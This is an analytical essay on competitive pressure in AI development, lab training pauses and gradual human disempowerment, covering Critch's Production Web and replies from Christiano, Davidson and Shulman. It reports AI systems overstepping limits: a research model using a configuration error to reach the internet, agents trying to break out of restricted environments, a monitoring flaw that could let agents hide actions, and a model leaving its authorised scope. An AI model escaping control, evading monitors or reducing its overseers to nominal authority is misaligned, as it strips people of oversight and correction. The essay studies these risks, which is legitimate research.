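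Another incident followed on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for at most eleven days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws this exposed.

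OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any leading company from stopping. But they followed accidents that exposed the companies to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In the growth calculation, a firm has reason to keep its checks when it bears enough of the losses they prevent. A harder test of the argument would be whether a company pauses because of a danger that falls mainly on outsiders while a close rival keeps going.

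The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches.

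### Attempts to slow down together

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

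Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators, which it could do alone at little disadvantage, but it won't slow development unless the industry agrees to slow down too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the prospectus that the company filed in October for its stock market listing. This position matches the conditional promises in Anthropic's scaling policy. It is also what one would expect, based on models of repeated races, from a company that wants restraint but cannot see what its rivals are doing. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information if companies let them publish what they find.

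The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes a similar approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the Trump administration to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that dropped its controls would mainly risk embarrassment.

State laws can do more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, also on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. Penalizing developers for breaking their own published rules works like the fine in the two-firm game, and publication lets rivals see some of each other's checks. But California lets developers decide much of what their frameworks contain, and they can publish weaker versions later.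 A law would have to set a minimum standard to stop developers from loosening their rules together.

### Whether pausing cost market share

If the argument is right, a developer that pauses will lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's revenue growth seems at first to fit this pattern. It slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third, when the company paused some of its training, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

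But OpenAI also paused in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributes Anthropic's slowdown mainly to unpopular models, problems with data retention and a strong release from OpenAI, and mentions claims that the season played a part. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) a figure well above the $40 billion reported in August. If that is even roughly right, OpenAI's pauses did not drive its customers away. OpenAI also cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Nobody can separate the effect of a pause from these other factors using quarterly totals.

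The pauses may also have been too short to have much effect. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of that lead. A six-month pause would be far more dangerous for Anthropic, because more than 80 per cent of its revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. A rival that kept working could replace most of what Anthropic sells. The events of 2026 suggest that developers can stop for a few weeks without falling far behind, but they don't show whether developers could stop for long enough to solve a difficult safety problem.

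Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less careful rivals. Here the company itself describes the alignment tax, though it warns of a possible slowdown rather than measuring one. The prospectus's risk section runs to 93 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and companies going public routinely disclose many things that might go wrong.

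Better data could settle the question. Many businesses buy AI from several developers through a single platform and can switch quickly. Researchers could compare each customer's monthly spending on each developer before and after a training pause, using developers that had not paused as a control. He and colleagues used a similar method to study engineers who adopted AI at different times. Researchers studying a pause would also need to know how much training each developer had stopped and for how long, and they would have to follow customers for at least six months, since a pause affects sales mainly by delaying the next model.

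The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best case to study, because OpenAI had planned a date for it. If customers who wanted its new capabilities moved to other developers after October, while similar customers who didn't need them stayed, OpenAI probably lost business because of the delay. Researchers would then have to find out whether those losses led the company to release its next model with weaker checks, which would support the argument much more strongly than lost sales alone.

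## Automated firms and institutions that no longer need people

A firm that has stopped reviewing its AI's decisions may still depend on people. Its staff can refuse to work, its customers can buy elsewhere, and a government can shut it down. For competition to make obedient AIs dangerous in the way Critch fears, firms and public institutions must also become able to function without people. Critch describes how that might happen in a set of short stories, and later writers have tried to explain what the stories leave out.

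### A group walking to a restaurant

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch illustrates a RAAP with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and the group still arrives. Talking the whole group out of going may be easier than keeping one friend from going. Critch suspects that AI could be similar. Aligning or shutting down one company's system may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all companies operate.

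Critch does not regard these processes as agents, and he thinks some of them are good. He supports a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, which could protect society no matter who took part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, explains "agent-agnostic" in terms of roles. To understand why a market failed, he would check whether it had monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what any particular firm did.

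### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with competing technology companies selling managers a software assistant that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle conflicts. It replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry, and firms that hold back from adopting it become less competitive.

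Heavily automated firms make deals faster, so they start to trade mostly with each other. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need, and Critch calls this network the *production web*. One member develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

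At this stage people are well off. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to bring a legal case against the firms, because antitrust law is based on consumer welfare. The firms have abandoned banks for digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are bad for them, the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. The firms no longer need to appease anyone, and less and less of their activity benefits people. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

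Critch tells the story three times with different details:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs automated first** | Management | Engineering | Management |
| **Jobs automated later** | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| **Banks** | Firms bypass them | Firms bypass them | Some automate and serve the web |
| **Governments** | Lose track of the firms | Lose track of the firms | Demand reports, but some loosen their rules |
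| **Ending** | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In version 1c, countries also compete through their laws. Countries with looser rules attract firms from the web, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. When some citizens ask for the web to be shut down, governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

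A fourth version, 1d, compresses events into about two years. Automated organisations build free homes and give homeowners cars, yachts and houses to keep them from supporting regulation.

Critch infers that the order of events matters little, because competitive pressure to produce pushes every version of his story toward more automation and less human control. Comparing the versions shows that his ending doesn't depend on managers losing their jobs before engineers. But the versions aren't independent evidence, since Critch wrote them all and gave each the same strong pressure. They don't show whether real competition would be that strong.

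### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch uses the idea of a control loop to explain why the process is robust. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. Similarly, when a bank is too slow for its customers, either they move to a faster one or the bank automates, and production speeds up again in both cases. If such a loop exists, one can predict that automation will displace people even without knowing which jobs will go first.

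The loop works only if slow firms lose business. A reviewer of Critch's post considered it among the most important on AI doom scenarios, but objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automated ones. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could answer most of these objections, but Critch's post doesn't include that work.

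Critch also describes a war in which keeping a human check makes no difference. Two countries threaten each other with all-out retaliation. In one version, a faulty detection system starts the war by itself. In the other, the system misinforms a team of people, who then follow their public instructions to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make war less likely in both versions, but the danger also comes from the practice of deterring threats with threats.

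There are two ways to explain the end of humanity in the Production Web. On an agent-focused account, many firms and AIs each contributed, and none was primarily to blame. This suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. On an agent-agnostic account, competition to increase production excluded people over time. This suggests reducing that competition to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways to do business. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary, but he leaves the question of how much competition is tolerable to further research.

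Gilbert expects the answer may include new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. That could help if the main problem is a monopoly that has captured its regulators. But breaking up a large firm also creates more competitors, which could strengthen the pressure Critch wants to reduce.

### How firms with shareholders come to produce for no one

Critch asserts but doesn't derive a crucial step in the story, that when the firms stop needing to appease people, their output stops benefiting people. But even a furniture maker that runs without staff and sells only to other automated firms has shareholders, who will still want dividends to spend on food and holidays. A group of firms that uses steel to build robots that dig ore for more steel gives its owners nothing to enjoy, and Critch doesn't explain why people who invested for profit would let that continue.

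His partial answer is that training has given the software opaque objectives and the boards are too overwhelmed to correct them. But if those objectives already conflict with the owners' wishes, the AIs are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and competition is not the whole explanation.

Competition among owners might also push them to postpone their own consumption. Suppose two automated firms start with equal capital and both earn 20 per cent a year on it. One pays out half its earnings and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other reinvests everything. After twenty years, the second firm has 85 per cent of their combined capital. Owners who want to keep their share of the economy therefore have a reason to keep reinvesting instead of spending. But they can still change their minds and spend the money unless they have lost control of the firm.

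### Why institutions serve people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain how people could lose control of economies, cultures and states. It defines such a system as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems can't run without them. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers must keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

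If AI can supply the work, attention and enforcement that institutions now need from people, institutions lose one reason to look after them. Nobody has to plan this change, and each AI may follow its instructions throughout. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the indirect influence they get from being needed because they have never seen a society without it. For the same reason, no historical case can show directly what would happen if that influence disappeared.

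Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have less and less control, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers a gradual loss of control the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned to its user and developer. Delegation alone doesn't make that loss permanent, since people routinely hand over decisions and keep the power to take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the loss as permanent only if people lose both their influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of restoring it.

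### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues. People can buy things because others pay them for useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, they lose this income and the leverage of being able to strike. The change could begin before AI is good enough to replace them, because firms and workers who expect automation will invest less in human skills.

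Wages may give little warning. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it can do every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly predicts that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI agents. Skilled workers in that period might reasonably conclude that AI is good for them.

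In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing economic power, because income no longer paid to workers goes to the owners of capital, who by default are people. Competition gives an owner no reason to let an AI keep the profits, since the AI can make just as much money for the owner. If AIs did earn wages, competition among copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them no savings. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. Davidson expects a few people to end up with most of the wealth, but he doesn't see why people as a whole would lose it.

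In the comments on Davidson's critique, Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a fixed share of an economy during a radical technological change. His co-author David Duvenaud made a similar point in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. The same could happen to a family today. If its savings grow by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 30 per cent, after twenty years it will be 2.65 times as rich but have only 1.4 per cent of its original share of the economy.

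However, the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so their history fits Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth at least as well. A commenter defending Kulveit noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, but this also fits Davidson's prediction at least as well. Another commenter answered that such restrictions apply to AIs at least as strongly as to people.

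Another reply comes closer to supplying Critch's missing step. An AI-run organisation could blur the line between consumption and investment, for example by buying ever more servers and recording them as a business expense. It would then direct resources towards its own growth without earning a wage or paying much tax. Davidson agreed that this was a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AIs prefer. This would still require owners who can't tell useful investment from waste, or who can't stop the waste. That is more plausible in a complex automated firm than in a furniture workshop, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how often it would happen.

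### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Harmful ideologies have always been limited by their need for living people to believe them and pass them on. A community ruined by its beliefs also tends to lose out to others. If AIs can write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive without human believers and do more damage.

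Kulveit and colleagues mention Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that suits machines. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another developer's model. Sydney did little harm, though, and people who found it fascinating did much of the spreading.

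Davidson accepts that AI could remove the old limit on harmful ideologies, but he argues that people with money will still decide which cultural products succeed. He also argues that anyone harmed by addictive content will visibly do badly, so others will copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what consumers want, and claims that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power, influence what Elon Musk thinks.

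Davidson pointed out that people would own the AIs that produce culture. But ownership gives little protection if the owners are companies competing for clicks, as many already are. A company can know that its content is bad for readers and still publish it because a rival would otherwise win their attention.

Another commenter was more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because the aristocracy had few defenders as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, groups that control only 1 per cent of the AI writers might still produce material about as engaging as everyone else's. People could then choose the side whose message they preferred. This would help defend human interests against an openly hostile ideology, but less against AIs that flatter their readers while encouraging them to hand over more decisions.

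### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and run the courts and offices. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel. Even a dictator has to worry about a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these restraints by generating most of the tax revenue, operating weapons, predicting protests and drafting laws too complex for citizens to follow. A country that refused to automate might fall behind its rivals, so even a government that valued the restraints would face pressure to give them up.

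The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from oil or other resources and depends less on taxing its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares AI revenue to oil and argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. The paper's claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Their experience suggests a different danger, that a state could pay its citizens well but give them little say in how it is run.

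*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposal for AI corporations, points out that people would still have the vote. They could elect governments that regulate those corporations and tax their profits to support people who have lost their jobs. The paper also suggests that taxes might discourage work less among AIs than among people, because AIs may not value leisure.

The disagreement is partly about whether formal power will still give people real control once the state no longer needs them. Kulveit compares voters and leaders to the British monarch, who has little control over the taxes the government still collects in the monarch's name. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and other monarchs gave way partly because they feared the same fate. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI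 takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others.

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose control. He describes a few leading countries and companies, run by dozens of people who have strong reasons to cooperate and could ask their AIs for advice. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. If government AIs are aligned to the state as an institution, officials may approve decisions they don't really make. If the AIs are aligned to the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

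This is the same difficulty as deciding who counts as the principal of a firm. But Davidson asked why officials would let AIs become loyal to the institution rather than to them, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goal of protecting its people. Kulveit's reply doesn't settle either question. Unless both are answered, the argument gives more reason to expect a state controlled by a few powerful people than one that no human controls.

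### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

Societies can use one system to correct another, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can also influence each other in harmful ways. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could use their profits to lobby for looser rules and promote the idea that handing decisions to AI is wise, which would increase their profits.

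If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax the profits and give everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it for their living, which would give it leverage over them. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income could feel forced to become "full-time activists" campaigning for larger payments to their own group. He also worries that people might come to see supporting a "legacy human" as irresponsible if the same resources could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings.

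Davidson suggests giving everyone a one-time grant of capital, funded by taxes on AI, and legally requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then not depend on an annual government payment. They would still need the state to protect their property, and they would have no wages to fall back on if it stopped.

Davidson also asked why the three systems, which start out serving people reasonably well, wouldn't keep each other doing so. The answer depends on how strongly each loss leads to another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each loss causes another half as large elsewhere. The losses are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If each loss instead causes another nine-tenths as large, the total is 100. If each loss causes another at least as large, the losses don't stop on their own. Kulveit and colleagues describe many of the connections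 but don't estimate their strength.

As people lose influence to AI, their resistance could make each further loss smaller. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for including feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the later Swing Riots against threshing machines. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood's writers won attention for their demands by striking. Jedlička thinks threatened workers may organise more effectively this time because many are highly skilled. He also expects the outcome to vary between the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

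These are good reasons to doubt that people everywhere would lose power smoothly. But the Luddites did not stop mechanised weaving, and Jedlička himself expects workers and firms that depend on AI to band together to defend it. Differences between countries could also fail to protect people if countries that keep humans in charge become weaker than those that don't, as happens in Critch's version 1c.

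### Whether the danger depends on misaligned AI

After considering the three systems, Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. He guesses that all people losing power despite technically aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Handing decisions to an aligned AI might even increase people's control, since the AI could pursue their goals more competently than they could.

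Kulveit rejects this conclusion, at least if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts among those wants tolerably well. He and Davidson may therefore disagree more about how much an AI must do for people to count as aligned than about what will happen. Others, including Christiano, object that sufficiently capable aligned AIs would help their principals avoid the whole process.

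Davidson tried to construct the best case for the danger. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting those companies' products. The AIs don't seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and anyone who wants to compete must use them. Eventually an AI diverts more than 99 per cent of the value it produces to its own aims, its owner gets the small remainder, and popular ideologies justify this. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because moderately aligned AIs could spend years on alignment research and fix the misalignment that the story depends on.

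Reducing competitive pressure would deal with Critch's process but might leave another route to a similar result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI required to protect human welfare could rationally leave people with authority in name only, because their power to override it hinders whatever it is trying to do.

Davidson would postpone much of the work on gradual disempowerment because a slow problem should be easier to understand and correct once it begins. Waiting makes early measurement important, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AIs spend without supervision. A government that waited would also need to know how far these figures could rise before it lost the power to reverse them. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the open research questions.

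## Whether aligned AIs would stop the process

If the furniture maker's AI is really trying to help, it should notice where the company is heading. It could warn the directors that cancelled reviews and increasingly automated suppliers may one day leave them with no control, and help them find a way to avoid this. Every rival's AI could do the same. This is the most serious objection to the idea that competition alone could make obedient AIs dangerous. In 2021, several researchers raised versions of it in the comments on Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

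### What an aligned company would do with its profits

Christiano accepted much of what Critch wrote about competition. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the same partners and produce about as efficiently as anyone else. But he asked at what point it would start using its resources against its own shareholders. Competition can force a company to produce and save a lot, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. People already compete, and most of what they make eventually turns into things that people want. Christiano didn't see why that would change if aligned AIs did the trading.

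He also asked why the AI chief executive in the Production Web doesn't sit down with the directors and explain when they can't tell whether the company is serving them. And he asked why, when food and oxygen run short, the AIs don't work as hard to secure them as they do to supply factories with electricity.

Critch answered that by then the board has cancelled its check-ins to keep up with its rivals, perhaps despite a warning from the AI.

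Christiano considered the AI in this answer misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its directors happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Similarly, an AI that takes someone's property and won't give it back when asked is misaligned, even if daily check-ins would have prevented this.

This is a strong objection to the end of Critch's story, because an AI that knows its directors will run out of drinking water and says nothing isn't trying to do what they want. It is weaker against the middle. Suppose the AI warns the directors that faster buying will tie them to worse suppliers, and they tell it to go ahead because a rival is gaining on them. The AI can be aligned by Christiano's definition, but its warning changes nothing because one board can't slow down the others. Honest AIs would rule out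 a disaster that surprises everyone, but people could still see one coming and fail to agree on how to stop it.

Another commenter pointed out that companies already aim for a high share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A retiree with a tiny stake in a chemical company may gain a few dollars when it stops filtering its waste, but lose the clean river behind her house. An AI that faithfully pursued a high share price would still stop the filtering.

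### Whether small failures add up

Critch thought it unsafe to treat an almost aligned AI as if it were perfectly aligned. The furniture maker's AI had a 37 per cent chance of placing 10,000 orders without a lapse. Over the million decisions in Critch's own example, the chance is effectively zero (0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

But the calculation assumes that lapses are independent, which is doubtful when the same model makes every decision. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model has a fault affecting everything it does. The chance that a million decisions are all faithful is still 99.99 per cent, but if the model has the fault, all million go wrong.

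Correction matters even more. Suppose each month's retraining moves the AI one unit further from what the directors want, and someone then corrects part of the gap.

| Share of the gap corrected each month | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 units |
| 2% | 50 units |
| None | Nowhere: it grows by 12 units a year |

If correction removes 20 per cent of the gap, the gap stops growing at 5 units, because correction then removes the one unit that retraining adds.

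The result depends on who corrects the AI. If the AI looks for its own errors, correction continues after the board cancels its meetings. Critch suggested that Christiano might believe in such a "basin of convergence", in which a sufficiently well-aligned AI becomes better aligned by itself. Critch doubted that the basin was wide, or that anyone could define it without considering how the AI's principal bargains with other people. If only the board's meetings correct the AI, correction stops when competition ends those meetings, and the gradual slippage that Critch describes becomes much more plausible.

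Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, but doing so didn't change his conclusion. The AIs in the story know they could do something much better for their principals, but they don't care. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that this was true.

### Strategy-stealing

Even perfectly aligned AIs might lose to rivals that pursue only growth. Critch worried that entities that use their resources only to acquire more would tend to beat those with other values, such as wanting people to have good relationships with their children.

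Christiano had examined a reason to doubt this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with aligned AIs can match any plan an unaligned AI uses to gain long-term influence. They would gain about as much influence relative to their starting resources, and could decide later how to use it. If unaligned AIs began with 1 per cent of the world's resources, they would end up with roughly 1 per cent of the influence. Christiano was interested in how the assumption could fail. The most obvious way was a failure of alignment, because people can't copy a misaligned AI's strategy if their own AIs won't follow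 it for them.

The assumption can also fail when one side has more to lose. One critic described a game in which player A values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while player B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If A waits, B gets the same options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning.

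If A presses the button, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A waits, B will press, because B expects 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 if it waits too. A can then expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Surrender gives A 2, so A surrenders. Both players had the same options, but A lost because it cared about avoiding ruin. A government that wants its citizens to survive could be in A's position when it faces a reckless rival, even if its AI gives perfect advice.

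### The cost of keeping human values

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, had asked a similar question about space. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), he imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty region of the universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

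Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they don't need to enjoy each star system before sending out the next ships and so can expand at nearly the maximum speed too. If the two civilisations split the region without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

Christiano applied this reasoning to an automated economy. He estimated that if owners save 99 per cent on average and one owner saves 95 per cent, her share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the percentages refer to income, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, her wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and her share would fall by only about 31 per cent.

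People's basic needs also don't grow in step with the economy. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal capital and earn the same return. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fixed amount each year on keeping people alive and comfortable. The second group could set aside enough capital to pay for that spending forever, and the rest would grow as fast as the first group's capital. If the spending equals a fraction *f* of the second group's first-year earnings, that group's share of the combined capital approaches (1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*).

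| Spending as a share of first-year earnings | Eventual share of capital |
|---|---|
| 7% | 48% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |

If people need only a small part of what the economy produces, caring for them creates almost no competitive disadvantage. This supports Christiano and Shulman's view. Critch agreed that the disadvantage is tiny in the long run, but he thought it could be decisive early on, while several powers are racing to develop AI.

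The table shows the conditions under which he would be right. If one group had to spend 70 per cent of its earnings on supporting people from the first day, roughly consumers' share of US GDP today, and its rival spent nothing, the group's share of their combined capital would fall to 23 per cent. If the economy first grew tenfold and this spending stayed the same, it would take only 7 per cent of earnings and would hardly matter. So the danger is greatest if ruthless competitors appear before automation has made people cheap to support. In practice, those competitors would also have to feed some people at that stage, which would narrow their advantage.

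Even a group with 23 per cent of a much larger economy would be rich if it could keep what it owned. Christiano therefore thought competition would most likely do harm through insecure property rights or war between blocs with different savings rates. He expected taxes and wartime seizures to move far more wealth than differences in saving would. If so, the most important agreements are those that stop a stronger bloc from taking a weaker one's wealth.

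Critch also described how ruthless companies might get their advantage. In his scenario, two cultures want to preserve human values, but a group that puts efficient business first emerges inside one of them. The shift is too subtle for leaders to negotiate over. The group makes its culture more productive, and by the time the other culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders have little power over the group. The second culture then lets a similar group grow. Each group's AIs are aligned with it throughout, but the people in both groups no longer care whether humanity survives.

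Christiano asked why such a group would outgrow people who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. Critch replied that these people would often find it easiest to gain influence by investing in the ruthless group's companies or copying them. The companies could then work together because they share simple values. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate better than mixed ones.

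Christiano did not think this followed. If American and Chinese widget makers both want to grow, an American firm that gives its methods away to Chinese firms will do worse than one that sells them, and selling them is also better for the United States. Critch said that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less when both would benefit, and planned to address the confusion in a new post. This is the weakest part of Critch's case, because both monopolies' shareholders would also gain from lower prices, so the example doesn't explain how the companies would come to overwhelm the people they work for.

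### Letting AIs design the bargain

If the remaining problem is a failure to agree, aligned AIs might solve that too. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that once each AI is aligned with its own user, people can ask the AIs to design more cooperative successors. She added that uncooperative AIs have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that others will do the same.

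The two-firm game about dropping checks shows how this could work. Suppose a company's AI adopts the rule that it will keep the checks if it can confirm that the rival follows the same rule, and otherwise drop them. Against a rival with the same rule, the company gets the 3 points for both firms keeping their checks instead of the 2 for both dropping them. Against any other rival, it does exactly as well as if it had always dropped its checks.

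Verification helps in that game, although trust alone didn't. If confirmation doesn't lower the company's score, the company risks nothing by adopting the rule. If confirming takes away 0.1 points, adopting the rule still raises the company's expected score whenever the chance that the rival has adopted it is above 10 per cent.

AIs may be able to verify each other's promises better than people can, since one program can in principle inspect another. Open-source game theory studies this possibility, and Critch saw an early example in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically. But a company could show its rival one program and run another, so someone would still have to check what the company actually runs. The companies' directors would also have to accept any agreement the AIs reached, and antitrust law might forbid it.

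Shulman doubted that people needed to do much technical research on cooperation among AIs, because smart aligned systems could do it. He thought the more important coordination problems came earlier, among the people developing AI. His view supports Kosoy's argument only if those people can get through the early period without much help. If an AI can't design an excellent treaty for another five years, it can't help a board that must decide this quarter whether to cancel its check-ins.

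### A few governments with honest advisers

Shulman's argument relied more on governments than on companies. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion, and China's was more than $14 trillion. The AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

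Shulman argued that if AIs were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, leaders would learn that unregulated competition was likely to kill them along with everyone else. Within a country, the AIs could help the government stop any company that tried to escape its control. Internationally, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and could accept a large alignment tax while still staying ahead of smaller countries.

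Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, because leaders would be protecting their own lives, whereas climate policy often requires them to make sacrifices for strangers. The comparison is persuasive for the end of the Production Web story, when people are running out of oxygen, but less so for the beginning. In the early years, an honest adviser would report that automating one more ministry or factory slightly increases a danger several decades away, a problem more like climate change. However, another commenter thought the slow versions of the story required people to repeatedly miss chances to coordinate, a degree of stupidity with no exact historical precedent.

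The argument also assumes that the great powers keep their lead. Shulman acknowledged that things could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers' AI or weapons before the superpowers could block them. Freely downloadable models lag only a short time behind the best closed ones, which suggests that a lead in software alone may not last long. If so, the great powers would have to rely on their control of chips and data centres, or on military force.

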